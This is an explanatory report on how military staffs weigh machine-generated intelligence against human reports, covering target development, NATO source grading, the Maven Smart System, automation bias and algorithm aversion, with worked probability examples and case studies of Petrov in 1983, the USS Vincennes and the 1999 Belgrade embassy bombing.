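# Trust in machine-generated intelligence and in human reports in military hierarchies

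## How sensor data and human reports reach a commander

Military commanders act on intelligence, which is information about an opponent and the surroundings that a staff has collected, checked and interpreted. Some of it comes from human reports, in which a soldier on patrol, an informant or an analyst notices something, forms a judgement and passes it on. Some comes from sensors, such as a drone's camera, a radar or a radio receiver, and software now often does the first sorting of what they record. Armed forces have graded human reports for decades, but they have much less experience with software that labels a vehicle as a tank or puts a building on a list of possible targets. A common fear is that officers will accept such output because it looks official. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that officers may also dismiss correct output, a danger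 that gets less emphasis.

Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which sorts data and suggests identifications, targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. For example, a program might mark three trucks in drone footage as probable rocket launchers and leave an officer to decide whether they are. In its observations on its own *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross distinguishes older systems from newer ones. The older ones apply rules that programmers wrote, so the same input always gives the same output. The newer ones use machine learning to compare an object with examples in their training data, and they output a degree of match.

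### The path of one suspected target

In an invented case, an opposing force may be storing rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* follows Shashank Joshi of The Economist in dividing the American process into six steps.

1. A commander asks for options.
2. The intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets, together with a list of places that forces must not strike.
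3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
5. A plans directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations staff issue orders to flying units.

Most of what anyone will later believe about the warehouse takes shape in the second step.

An informant tells his handler, a soldier, that trucks unload long crates at a yard at night. The handler can see the man, notice whether he hesitates, and ask how he came to be near the yard, but everyone further up the chain of command sees only the handler's written report. Meanwhile, a drone separately films the yard, and software first comes in when this footage is processed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies the US military with imagery and maps, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the benefits of its detection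 models include "directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real-time". So the imagery analyst starts from an alert that points to one hour of footage, with boxes already drawn around the trucks.

Both items then go into a database. The draft second edition of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* calls this step collation. Staff register each item and log it, file it or mark it on a map. The draft predicts increasing automation here but says people will always do some of the sifting. An all-source analyst, who combines different kinds of intelligence, then reads the informant's report alongside the detections. Both are evidence of trucks, but only the informant has said anything about rockets. That difference is easy to lose if a map later shows a single symbol for the warehouse.

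If the analyst thinks the warehouse matters, it becomes a candidate target, which the US defines as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" (quoted in Aftergood, 2016). A targeting analyst builds an electronic folder for it. Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), which later rules may have partly replaced, the folder holds the target's name, location, function and significance, the expected effect of an attack, nearby civilian sites and the sources. The analyst must take the basic entries from the Modernized Integrated Database if it contains them.

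That makes it a database of record, the one an organisation treats as authoritative and officially uses for targets or assessments. If the record lists the warehouse as an army depot, the folder begins with "army depot", even if the town has since turned the building into a market. The analyst can't correct the record, because only accounts belonging to the "responsible producer", the office with authority over that part of the database, can alter it. Other authorised users submit a data change request, which the producer reviews. Such a request is a challenge, an act by which someone in the chain questions an output and obliges others to re-examine it. Complaining informally to a colleague is not a challenge, because it obliges nobody to act. Records do go out of date, and Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that a failure to update one was the most likely cause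 of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

The next stage, target vetting, should catch such errors. Vetting checks that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current; for the warehouse, someone has to ask whether the rockets are still there and who else uses the building. According to the job description on the DoD Cyber Exchange, senior targeting analysts present candidates to the intelligence agencies for vetting and then to the commander for approval. The agencies vote on each target. In a sample folder from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur and the National Security Agency abstains. The NGA concurs but comments that an "Unidentified Area" on the target graphic should read "Recreation Area" and that the folder lacks its statement on collateral damage. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't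 say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes the manual's rule that a folder without that statement "should not be vetted". The sample is fictional, but it gives a fair idea of vetting, in which the agencies look mostly at the folder and nobody meets the informant.

The weaponeer works from the building's vulnerabilities and a proposed aimpoint. The lawyer needs an estimate of the harm to nearby people and buildings, which depends on someone having recorded what is there. When the commander is shown the warehouse, it may be one line on a ranked list, with a proposed weapon beside it and a staff officer ready to brief. Software can contribute to any of these stages or merge them. The ICRC warns that a system that combines several analyses into a single output may leave its user to judge only whether to rely on it.

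### How staff grade a human report

Under NATO doctrine, evaluators rate each item with a letter for the source, which the draft calls the "collection capability", and a number for the information itself.

| Number | How credible the information is | Letter | How reliable the source is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely credible | A | Completely reliable |
| 2 | Probably true | B | Usually reliable |
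| 3 | Possibly true | C | Fairly reliable |
| 4 | Doubtful | D | Not usually reliable |
| 5 | Improbable | E | Unreliable |
| 6 | No basis for judging | F | No basis for judging |

An older NATO standard from 2003, whose definitions Valentina Dragos copied into a working group's online forum, reserves the A for a "tried and trusted source". A source with past successes about whom some doubt remains gets a B. If the handler's informant is such a source, and his story about the crates fits what the analysts already know, his report is a B2. Evaluators have to rate the source and the claim independently, so that a good reputation does not raise the rating of a weak claim. If the same man next week reports something improbable, such as a submarine in the town's canal, he is still a B, and the report is a B5. A stranger who walks in with the story about the crates might get an F2, where the F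 means that nobody knows yet how reliable he is.

The two-character rating is less exact than it looks because, as NATO acknowledges, it rests partly on the evaluator's subjective judgement. NATO also asks the analyst to consider whether the source had access to what he describes, which the rating does not show. A footnote says that formal grading is "not always necessary", so a report may go ungraded, though analysts should still evaluate it mentally.

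An informal note ranks lower. Suppose the imagery analyst messages a colleague that the east end of the warehouse looks like a clinic to her. The note has no grade, serial number or database entry. Her colleague knows how good her eye is and can weigh the note well enough, but an officer two headquarters up can't, and will probably never see it. To turn the note into a formal report, somebody has to register it under a name and a date, and preferably rate it. Registration matters because the source line in the sample target folders consists of a report's serial number, originator and date, and for her message that line would be blank. The line also omits the grade, so a reader who wonders how much of the case rests on a B2 informant would have to look up the original report.

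A rating such as B2 applies to one report. Once analysts have combined the evidence, they use different scales to express how sure they are of the conclusion. In the NATO draft, high confidence requires good information from several collection capabilities, while fragmentary information or a dubious source allows only low confidence. Analysts state probability in separate terms. "The warehouse is likely to contain rockets", for example, means that they put the probability at 60 to 90 per cent.

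### What a machine output carries instead

Machine outputs often come with a number too. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports an "85% confidence prediction" that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends artillery against it. On NATO's scale 85 per cent would be "likely", so the output resembles an analyst's estimate. But an analyst has weighed the available evidence, including reasons to doubt it, whereas a detection model's score reflects how closely the object matches the labelled examples used to train the model. Somebody has to test the model on comparable images to find out whether 85 out of 100 vehicles given that score really are tanks.

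NATO's procedure partly allows evaluators to give a detection model a letter grade, as they do an informant, because it requires them to draw on the known accuracy of a sensor system when they assess its information. This works tolerably for a radar whose error engineers have measured. A detection model's accuracy is harder to pin down because it varies with how closely the scene resembles the model's training data, so a grade earned over open desert would be a poor guide to its accuracy in a foggy town. The ICRC also points out that an adversary's deception can quickly make the training data obsolete.

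The NGA has taken two steps in this direction. In June 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described a template that goes around every AI-generated product and carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), Breaking Defense reported. The label identifies a product's origin but not its reliability. The agency has also set out to evaluate computer-vision models by a consistent method, according to SpaceNews. This is closer to the letter on the NATO scale because it rates the source. Neither step provides an equivalent of the scale's number, which would be a judgement by someone outside the system on whether a particular detection is credible. Classified procedures may go further.

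### The Maven Smart System

This report refers most often to the Maven Smart System, the platform the US military uses to combine intelligence and develop targets. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme that applied machine learning to drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over and built the present platform. According to Defense One, the platform's core functions are generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing the damage after a strike. To generate targets, it cross-references open sources with closed ones such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. A language model, at first Anthropic's Claude, was added later to help users operate the other parts.

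Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven's display marks potential targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines. Another tool proposes which weapon to use on each target. Palantir has said in public demonstrations that the system draws on more than 150 data sources. Commanders can have it list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, Klare writes. Much of Maven's appeal is that it puts all this in one place. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that it replaces "eight or nine systems" with one display. By September he was giving the number as "six, eight, ten", Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

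Use of the Maven Smart System has grown fast. In May 2024 a new contract was to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the top US operational headquarters (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Since 1 October, Marine Corps units at every level have had instructions to give authorised personnel their own accounts (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Many of these users will never work on targeting, because the platform also holds troop records and supply data.

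Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. That figure, about 340 a day, does not separate targets the software proposed from those planners had listed before the war. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. The same report describes a letter of 9 March in which Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding.

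### People inside the machine output, software around the human report

Informants' reports and Maven's output overlap a good deal. Before a model can find a truck, people have to label examples of trucks, a process "where the human actually identifies the object" (Breaking Defense, 2024), and their mistakes can end up in the model. People also type the entries in the database of record and draw up the no-strike lists. According to the Reuters report, Maven takes in written intelligence reports along with satellite and radar data, so a symbol on its map may rest largely on what one informant told one handler.

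Human reports now exist mostly in software. A program stores and tags the handler's text, and analysts later find it only if a search returns it. This can make one source look like several. NATO warns of circular reporting, in which intermediate units pass on the same single-source report until it seems to confirm itself. If the informant's claim about rockets enters the fused picture and another headquarters repeats it from there, an analyst may count one man's claim as two separate reports. Machine intelligence and human reports therefore differ in degree, and it is useful to find out who or what produced each part of a given item.

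### Trust, reliance and their errors

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on its output or ending a search because of it. In *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) hold that positive expectations of a system's behaviour are enough for trust, whether or not one thinks machines have motives. Trust and reliance often don't match. An officer who thinks poorly of a targeting program may still accept its output when tired and facing a backlog, while one who admires it may check every result by hand. Questionnaires mostly measure trust. To observe reliance, Kahn and colleagues had people identify a target, gave them advice and recorded whether they changed their answer.

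Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a warehouse because the software has labelled it a rocket store, although the footage shows men carrying furniture. In an error of omission, a person misses something the machine did not flag, as when an analyst who receives no alert never opens the hour of video that shows a launcher driving past.

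Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Calibrated reliance lies between these errors. It means relying on a source as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. For example, an analyst might accept a model's tank detections in open desert, where tests have gone well, but check each one by eye in a town. The same standard applies to human sources. In the warehouse case, it would mean relying on the detection model for the trucks and on a B2 informant for the rockets, and sending someone to find out about the clinic.

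## When relying on a machine is a mistake and when it is not

An officer can be right to rely on a machine even if it turns out to be wrong. If a machine is right nine times in ten, an officer who follows it in the tenth case has done nothing wrong, provided they had no way to tell that case from the others. Whether someone has shown automation bias depends on what they knew, or could have found out, before the result came in.

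Conversely, an officer who ignores good evidence against the machine's output and gets lucky has still shown automation bias, although probably nobody will ever investigate.

### A town with twenty military buildings

In a hypothetical town of 100 buildings, 20 are military. A detection program flags 90 per cent of the military buildings and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the civilian ones. It therefore flags 18 military buildings and 8 civilian ones. If an officer picks one of these 26 at random, the probability that it is military is 18/26, or about 69 per cent.

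The chance that a flagged building is military is lower than the 90 per cent many people would guess. The town has four times as many civilian buildings as military ones, so even a small error rate produces eight false flags. In a town with only two military buildings, the same program would flag about a dozen buildings, and on average fewer than two of them would be military. The officer would be right to trust a flag much less there.

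Whether 69 per cent is good enough depends on what the officer does next. It is enough to justify sending a drone for another look, but an officer who struck every flagged building would hit a civilian one about three times in ten.

Now an analyst studies one of the flagged buildings and reports that it is civilian. Her record is that she calls 80 per cent of civilian buildings civilian, and also 10 per cent of military ones. So she is eight times as likely to say "civilian" about a civilian building as about a military one, and her report should divide the odds that the building is military by eight. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence:

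- Odds after the flag: 18 to 8, or 2.25 to 1
- Odds after her report: 2.25 × 1/8, or about 0.28 to 1
- Probability that the building is military: 0.28 / 1.28, or about 22 per cent

Counting buildings gives the same answer. Ten such towns contain 180 flagged military buildings and 80 flagged civilian ones. The analyst reports 18 of the military buildings and 64 of the civilian ones as civilian. Of the 82 flagged buildings reported as civilian, 18 are therefore military.

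The program is more accurate than she is over the whole town, misjudging 10 buildings in 100 while she misjudges 18. But an officer who sided with the program about these buildings for that reason would be wrong nearly four times out of five. The flag multiplies the odds by nine and her report divides them by eight, so the probability stays near the 20 per cent he started from.

If he still orders a strike because of the flag, he shows automation bias, and this is just as true in the 22 cases out of 100 where the building turns out to be military. If she had said "military" instead, the probability that the building was military would have risen to 91 per cent.

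### When both reports rest on one record

Dividing by eight is correct only if the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, a condition statisticians call conditional independence. Among the civilian buildings, she has to be equally likely to say "civilian" whether or not the program flagged the building, and the same has to be true among the military ones.

This condition fails when the program and the analyst rely on the same record. Suppose the program's eight false flags all come from old entries in the database of record, which still list buildings the army has left as army depots. The analyst is busy, so she opens the same entries, reads "army depot" and reports "military". The officer believes he has two sources and raises his estimate from 69 to 91 per cent. He should have stayed at 69, because her report would have been the same whether or not the building was still a depot.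 In the ten towns, she clears none of the 80 wrongly flagged buildings, while an analyst with her own information would have cleared 64.

Partial overlap is probably more common and harder to notice. The analyst may be misled by the same features that caused the program's error, such as a long roof with trucks parked outside, even if she never opens the record. If she recognises only 40 per cent of the wrongly flagged civilian buildings as civilian, instead of 80, her "civilian" report divides the odds by four, and the probability falls to 36 per cent instead of 22. Her "military" report is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it raises the probability only to 77 per cent.

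An analyst is therefore useful as a check mainly because she knows something the program does not, even if she is not the better judge. A mediocre observer who walked past the building last week can be more useful than an excellent one who reads the same file as the software. NATO warns of a similar problem with human sources, circular reporting, but when a program has merged dozens of inputs, the officer may be unable to find out whether the old record was among them. He then can't know how far to trust the agreement between the program and the analyst.

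### Evidence within the user's reach

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes contrary evidence part of the definition of automation bias. On this view, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction may be showing automation bias if his flight instruments visibly contradict it, but not if he has no contrary evidence available.

They then distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, the user never looks at the contrary evidence, which they regard as a form of negligence. In strong automation bias, the user has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Their example of strong bias comes from an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the pathologists gave up their own estimate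 for the program's. This improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times.

Evidence against the machine's output counts only if the user could have reached it. Jovchevski and colleagues take this to mean information that a person with the right training could have recognised as contradictory by making a proper effort. A file on the network does not qualify if opening it would take an hour and the decision is due in a minute. They apply this to Lavender, a program the Israeli military used to list suspected fighters in Gaza. If analysts had no time to verify the names, they argue, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias. The example is disputed, because Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. The principle still seems right, and it shifts the blame from the analyst to whoever decided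 how much time the analyst had.

This definition is a little narrower than the one used here. An officer who hears that a flagged building has a 69 per cent chance of being military, and acts as if it were certainly military, has relied on the flag too much even if nobody contradicted it. He misjudged the strength of the evidence he had, and he could have avoided this mistake without a second source.

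A harder objection concerns people who defer because they doubt themselves. A pathologist who is unsure of her estimate and has seen the program do well may be rational to adopt its figure. One of two replies from Jovchevski and colleagues is that results determine whether reliance is well calibrated, however confident the user is. That reply is weak, since a single bad result cannot show that a decision was unreasonable when the pathologist made it. At most, the 67 changes taken together suggest that those pathologists switched somewhat too readily.

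Their other reply is better. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively thinks an applicant is creditworthy, while a scoring program rates her a high risk. The officer knows that the program's data contain too few people with irregular incomes like hers, yet he defers to it because it has generally served him well. He ignores a specific reason to trust the program less in this case. An analyst makes the same mistake by accepting a detection in a foggy town despite knowing that the model's good record comes from open desert.

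Experimenters can rarely see what a person had reason to believe, so they tend to count results. Kahn and colleagues recorded automation bias when someone switched to wrong advice from an algorithm, and algorithm aversion when someone rejected correct advice. By that count, an officer in the invented town who sent a drone to all 26 flagged buildings would have shown automation bias eight times, which would be unfair to him. Their design partly addresses this problem. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft in the picture against a printed guide, so people who followed wrong advice had contrary evidence in front of them. But participants had at most ten seconds for their first identification, and it is debatable whether that gave them enough time to use the evidence.

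### Why people check an accurate machine less

Research suggests that a more accurate machine can cause more automation bias, even though it gives wrong advice less often. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the experiments in medicine and in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Kahn and colleagues quote the review as finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was "constantly highly accurate" than with automation whose accuracy varied.

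Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the comparison is slightly different, because it is between steady and uneven performance. When a machine sometimes performs poorly, its users get regular reminders to check it. Lyell and Coiera also caution that the studies report automation bias in very different ways, and that few tested whether it was significantly more common than the errors people make without a machine.

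Checking takes effort, so someone who has checked 50 outputs and found nothing wrong will probably put less effort into the fifty-first. Checking less is not in itself a mistake. An analyst who spent ten minutes verifying each output of a program that errs once in a thousand would waste time she could spend on video nobody has looked at.

Relying on a machine can become a mistake when its user stops checking the outputs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Program A is wrong in 10 outputs out of 100. Its user knows this, checks carefully and catches 8 of the errors, so 2 get through. Program B is wrong in only 3 out of 100, but its user has stopped checking, so all 3 get through, more than with program A even though program B is more accurate. If program B were wrong only once in 100, fewer errors would get through than with program A, even though its user still follows every wrong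 output. An experiment that measures the share of wrong outputs people follow would report more automation bias with program B in both cases. A commander can learn little from this share unless he also knows how many outputs are wrong.

Relying on a machine is most dangerous when its accuracy drops without anyone noticing. The medical article *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch errors in a system that has generally been reliable, when they have several other tasks and are at the end of a shift. It adds that a machine-learning system may not fail safely when an input is unlike its training data, and may instead produce a confident wrong answer. An army that moves to a new region faces both problems, because the model makes more errors there and the staff bring habits they formed in the old region.

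Researchers can create such habits on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists did far worse on the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The study had no group that saw errors from the start, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the early correct suggestions. But in earlier work cited by Kupfer and colleagues (2023) in *Check the box!*, people who had seen system errors during training later checked more.

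Lyell and Coiera's review also found automation bias in single tasks, typically in diagnosis, where verifying the answer is complicated. Human-factors researchers had mostly seen it as a problem of people doing several things at once, such as pilots who fly and monitor at the same time. Deciding what a building is for is more like diagnosis than like watching a dial. An analyst with nothing else to do may still accept the program's answer because checking it properly would take several databases and a telephone call.

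### Two errors that can occur together

People trust some machine outputs more than others, and they should, because accuracy differs from case to case. Automation bias, which looks like too much trust, and algorithm aversion, which looks like too little, are therefore not opposite ends of one scale with the right level of trust in the middle.

Suppose a program produces 100 detections. It gets 48 right and 2 wrong in the desert, and 32 right and 18 wrong in a town. Five officers each handle these detections differently.

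| What the officer does | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts half of each kind, at random | 10 | 40 |
| Accepts everything in town, rejects everything in the desert | 18 | 48 |
| Accepts everything in the desert, checks in town and misjudges 6 | 5 | 3 |

The fifth officer checks the town detections by eye, misses three errors and throws out three good detections. The first three officers fit on a single scale of trust, with the third halfway between the other two. The fourth accepts nearly as many wrong outputs as the officer who accepts everything, and also rejects more than half of the right ones. Telling him to trust the machine less would make him accept fewer wrong outputs but reject at least as many right ones. He needs to know where the machine works, which is how the fifth officer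 keeps both kinds of error low.

Kahn and colleagues accept part of this. They call the two errors conceptually distinct and say that someone free of automation bias may still be averse to algorithms. But they also hold that high automation bias necessarily means low aversion, and the fourth officer is a counterexample. Their own results support treating the errors as separate. West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm less often than comparable civilians did, yet they rejected correct advice about as often. Some of those rejections may have had little to do with algorithms, since Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

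The same person can go from trusting a machine too much to trusting it too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues, whose participants at first expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. They also cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had seen an algorithm err avoided it afterwards, even though it still did better than they did. An analyst might thus accept a new program's output without question, find an embarrassing mistake in it, and then ignore the program for months.

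### Petrov and the satellite warning of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, is the best-known example of a person who was right to reject a machine's warning. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and the usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

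The fact that no missiles arrived does not settle whether he judged well. In later interviews he gave several reasons, which differ in kind.

One was the number of missiles. Petrov expected an American first strike to involve hundreds, and five made no military sense. The figure of five came from the very system he doubted, so it was not a separate observation, but he added knowledge about how wars start, which the computer did not have. To use invented figures, if there was a 1 in 100 chance that a real attack would begin with so few missiles, and a 1 in 2 chance that a faulty system would report so few, then the report of only five would by itself divide the odds of an attack by 50. Real attacks were also far rarer than technical faults, so he was in the position of an officer in a town with hardly any military buildings.

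He also knew that the system was new and thought it had gone into service too early. That was a reason to give its warnings less weight, but it had no bearing on whether missiles were in the air that night.

Only two pieces of evidence were independent observations. Operators watching the satellites' visual images could not confirm a launch, although the light made it hard to see much. Ground radars, which used different equipment in a different place and so could not share the satellites' error, detected nothing. But radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence in the first minutes, and Petrov gave his verdict before it became strong evidence.

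On this account he was right to reject the warning, and doing so was not algorithm aversion, because he had good reason to think the machine less reliable than the alternative. His decision looks less clear in light of his own remarks that he had a gut feeling and that the chances were about even. If he thought there was a 50 per cent chance of an attack, his decision is easier to defend by its consequences than by his confidence. If he wrongly reported a false alarm, the radars would correct the error within minutes, whereas wrongly reporting an attack might have set off preparations that were hard to stop.

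Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made the story public in the 1990s, so the evidence for the false alarm and Petrov's role in it does not come from Petrov alone. But Petrov is the only source for what he thought in the bunker, and in what order. He described it years later, and by his own account he had not filled in the log at the time, for which his superiors reprimanded him. The popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence. He had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have based a decision to launch on a single system.

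### What the Vincennes's computers displayed

The USS Vincennes is often cited as the opposite case, in which the machine was right and people overrode it. Kahn and colleagues describe it this way, as do Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), who write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the Aegis combat system identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports only half of this account.

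On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and flew towards the ship. It was 27 minutes behind schedule. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

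The investigators had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare what the system had recorded with what crew members had told each other.

| | What Aegis recorded for the aircraft | What crew members reported aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder signal | Mode III, code 6760, and nothing else | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | A steady climb, past 12,000 feet when the captain fired | Falling |
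| Speed | Between 371 and 385 knots in the last minute or so | Increasing |
| Type of aircraft | No identification from the sensors | "F-14" |

A transponder answers a radio query with a code. The recorded code fitted an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. In his endorsement of the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that an attacker could easily use Mode III as a disguise. He added that Aegis had never been advertised as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that people still had to make that judgement. The crew therefore had no correct identification to reject, but there were correct measurements, above all of altitude, from which someone could have inferred that the aircraft was probably not attacking.

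The displays also carried wrong information, some of it entered by people. An operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track coming out of Iran. Then the officer responsible for identification saw a Mode II signal on his console and announced a possible F-14. The equipment does seem to have received such a signal once. Crowe thought it might have come from another aircraft, since the console did not follow a moving target automatically and the operator had aimed it at the area around Bandar Abbas. Another crew member typed "F-14" onto the large screen as a tag, so anyone who looked at it afterwards saw a human guess displayed as part of the tactical picture. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that entering the aircraft into the system this way created "a positive, authoritative identification".

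The error about altitude arose differently. The petty officer who coordinated tactical information had the correct figure on his console, and it was rising, but he reported over the internal circuit at every opportunity that the aircraft was descending, and in the end he was shouting it. Medical experts whom the investigators consulted suggested that under stress he had made the data fit the attack he expected. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on. Crist noted that this officer could have seen they were wrong by glancing at his own console. The officer explained that the reports came from people he knew to be reliable and that he "had no reason to doubt them."

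Captain Will Rogers was busy with the gunboats and relied on what this officer told him. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe wrote that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. This is the same problem as the shared record, but with spoken reports. If the four reports of a descent had been independent and each had multiplied the odds of an attack by four, together they would have multiplied the odds by 256. If three of the men were repeating what they had heard from the first, all four reports together multiplied the odds only by four.

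One officer did see that the aircraft was slowly climbing, and he told the captain and the air-threat adviser that it was "possible COMAIR" (a commercial airliner). The captain raised his hand in acknowledgment. The officer's remark obliged nobody to check the altitude again, so it was not a challenge in the sense used here. On the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, one crew member read the code and the altitude and took the aircraft for an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims. A shipmate recalled that both of them told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told.

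It is uncertain whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and the captain had very little time. After the engagement, Crowe himself at first repeated the crew's version to the public, saying that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported when the investigation came out.

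On the Vincennes, the petty officer misreported his display, the adviser did not look at his, and the captain's screen left out the altitude. Nobody considered the machine's advice and chose his own judgment over it, so algorithm aversion is a poor name for what happened. The clearest case of excessive reliance was the adviser's trust in his colleagues' reports, which he could have checked in a second or two. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, the missile system misclassified friendly aircraft and its operators accepted the classification.

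Press reports gave a simpler account before the investigation was public. Time's *blaming men not machines* reported, from leaked results, that the operators had been blamed. Crowe's view was more mixed, since he wrote that Aegis had performed as designed but also recommended changing its displays so that a captain could see on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

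## Why an official-looking output may be harder to challenge than an analyst's report

On the Vincennes, the wrong guess about the aircraft was on the large screen, while the better one was only a spoken remark. People who fear blind deference to machines expect a similar imbalance between software and analysts. Their argument has four premises:

1. An official format, an exact number and a place in the database of record make people think that somebody has checked an item.
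2. An officer can ask an analyst how she knows something, whereas a machine output often hides its sources and their age.
3. Whoever doubts the output has to prove that it is wrong.
4. A mistaken challenge harms a career more than a mistaken acceptance does.

If the first two premises are true, people suspect errors too rarely, and if the last two are true, they stay silent even when they do suspect one. Each premise has some merit, but much of what they describe happens with any official record, whether a person or a machine produced it.

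### Why official items look checked

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a good example of the first premise, though it involved no artificial intelligence. American aircraft hit the embassy on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the mistake to Congress in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

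The CIA had a street address for the target headquarters but no coordinates, and none of the three maps its staff consulted showed the building. An officer estimated the position with a land-navigation technique that soldiers use for distant or inaccessible points. It gives only an approximate location, and it led him to the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. The CIA reviewed the target at three meetings, but no one asked how he had located it. The target package then went out with no warning about the location, and the mistake, Tenet said, "took on the mantle of fact", as reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate.

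The exact coordinates probably made the location harder to challenge. A rough estimate looks the same as a surveyed position when both are written as coordinates, just as a model's figure of 85 per cent looks the same whether or not the model has been tested.

Further checks then made the target look safer to strike without independently verifying it. Reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database, where an imagery analyst had entered the same coordinates. They also searched for protected sites nearby and found none, because every database still had the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, four miles away. At the *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, an American official told reporters that planners relied on "all-source and automated" databases, which in this case did not include the embassy's move.

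A vetted item is usually more reliable than a chat message, so an officer is sensible to trust it more. It is a mistake, though, to assume that someone has made a particular check because others have made different ones. Tenet said that the databases existed to catalogue targets, and that staff gave foreign embassies little attention because embassies are not targets. The same database could therefore deserve a good deal of trust about a barracks but very little about an embassy.

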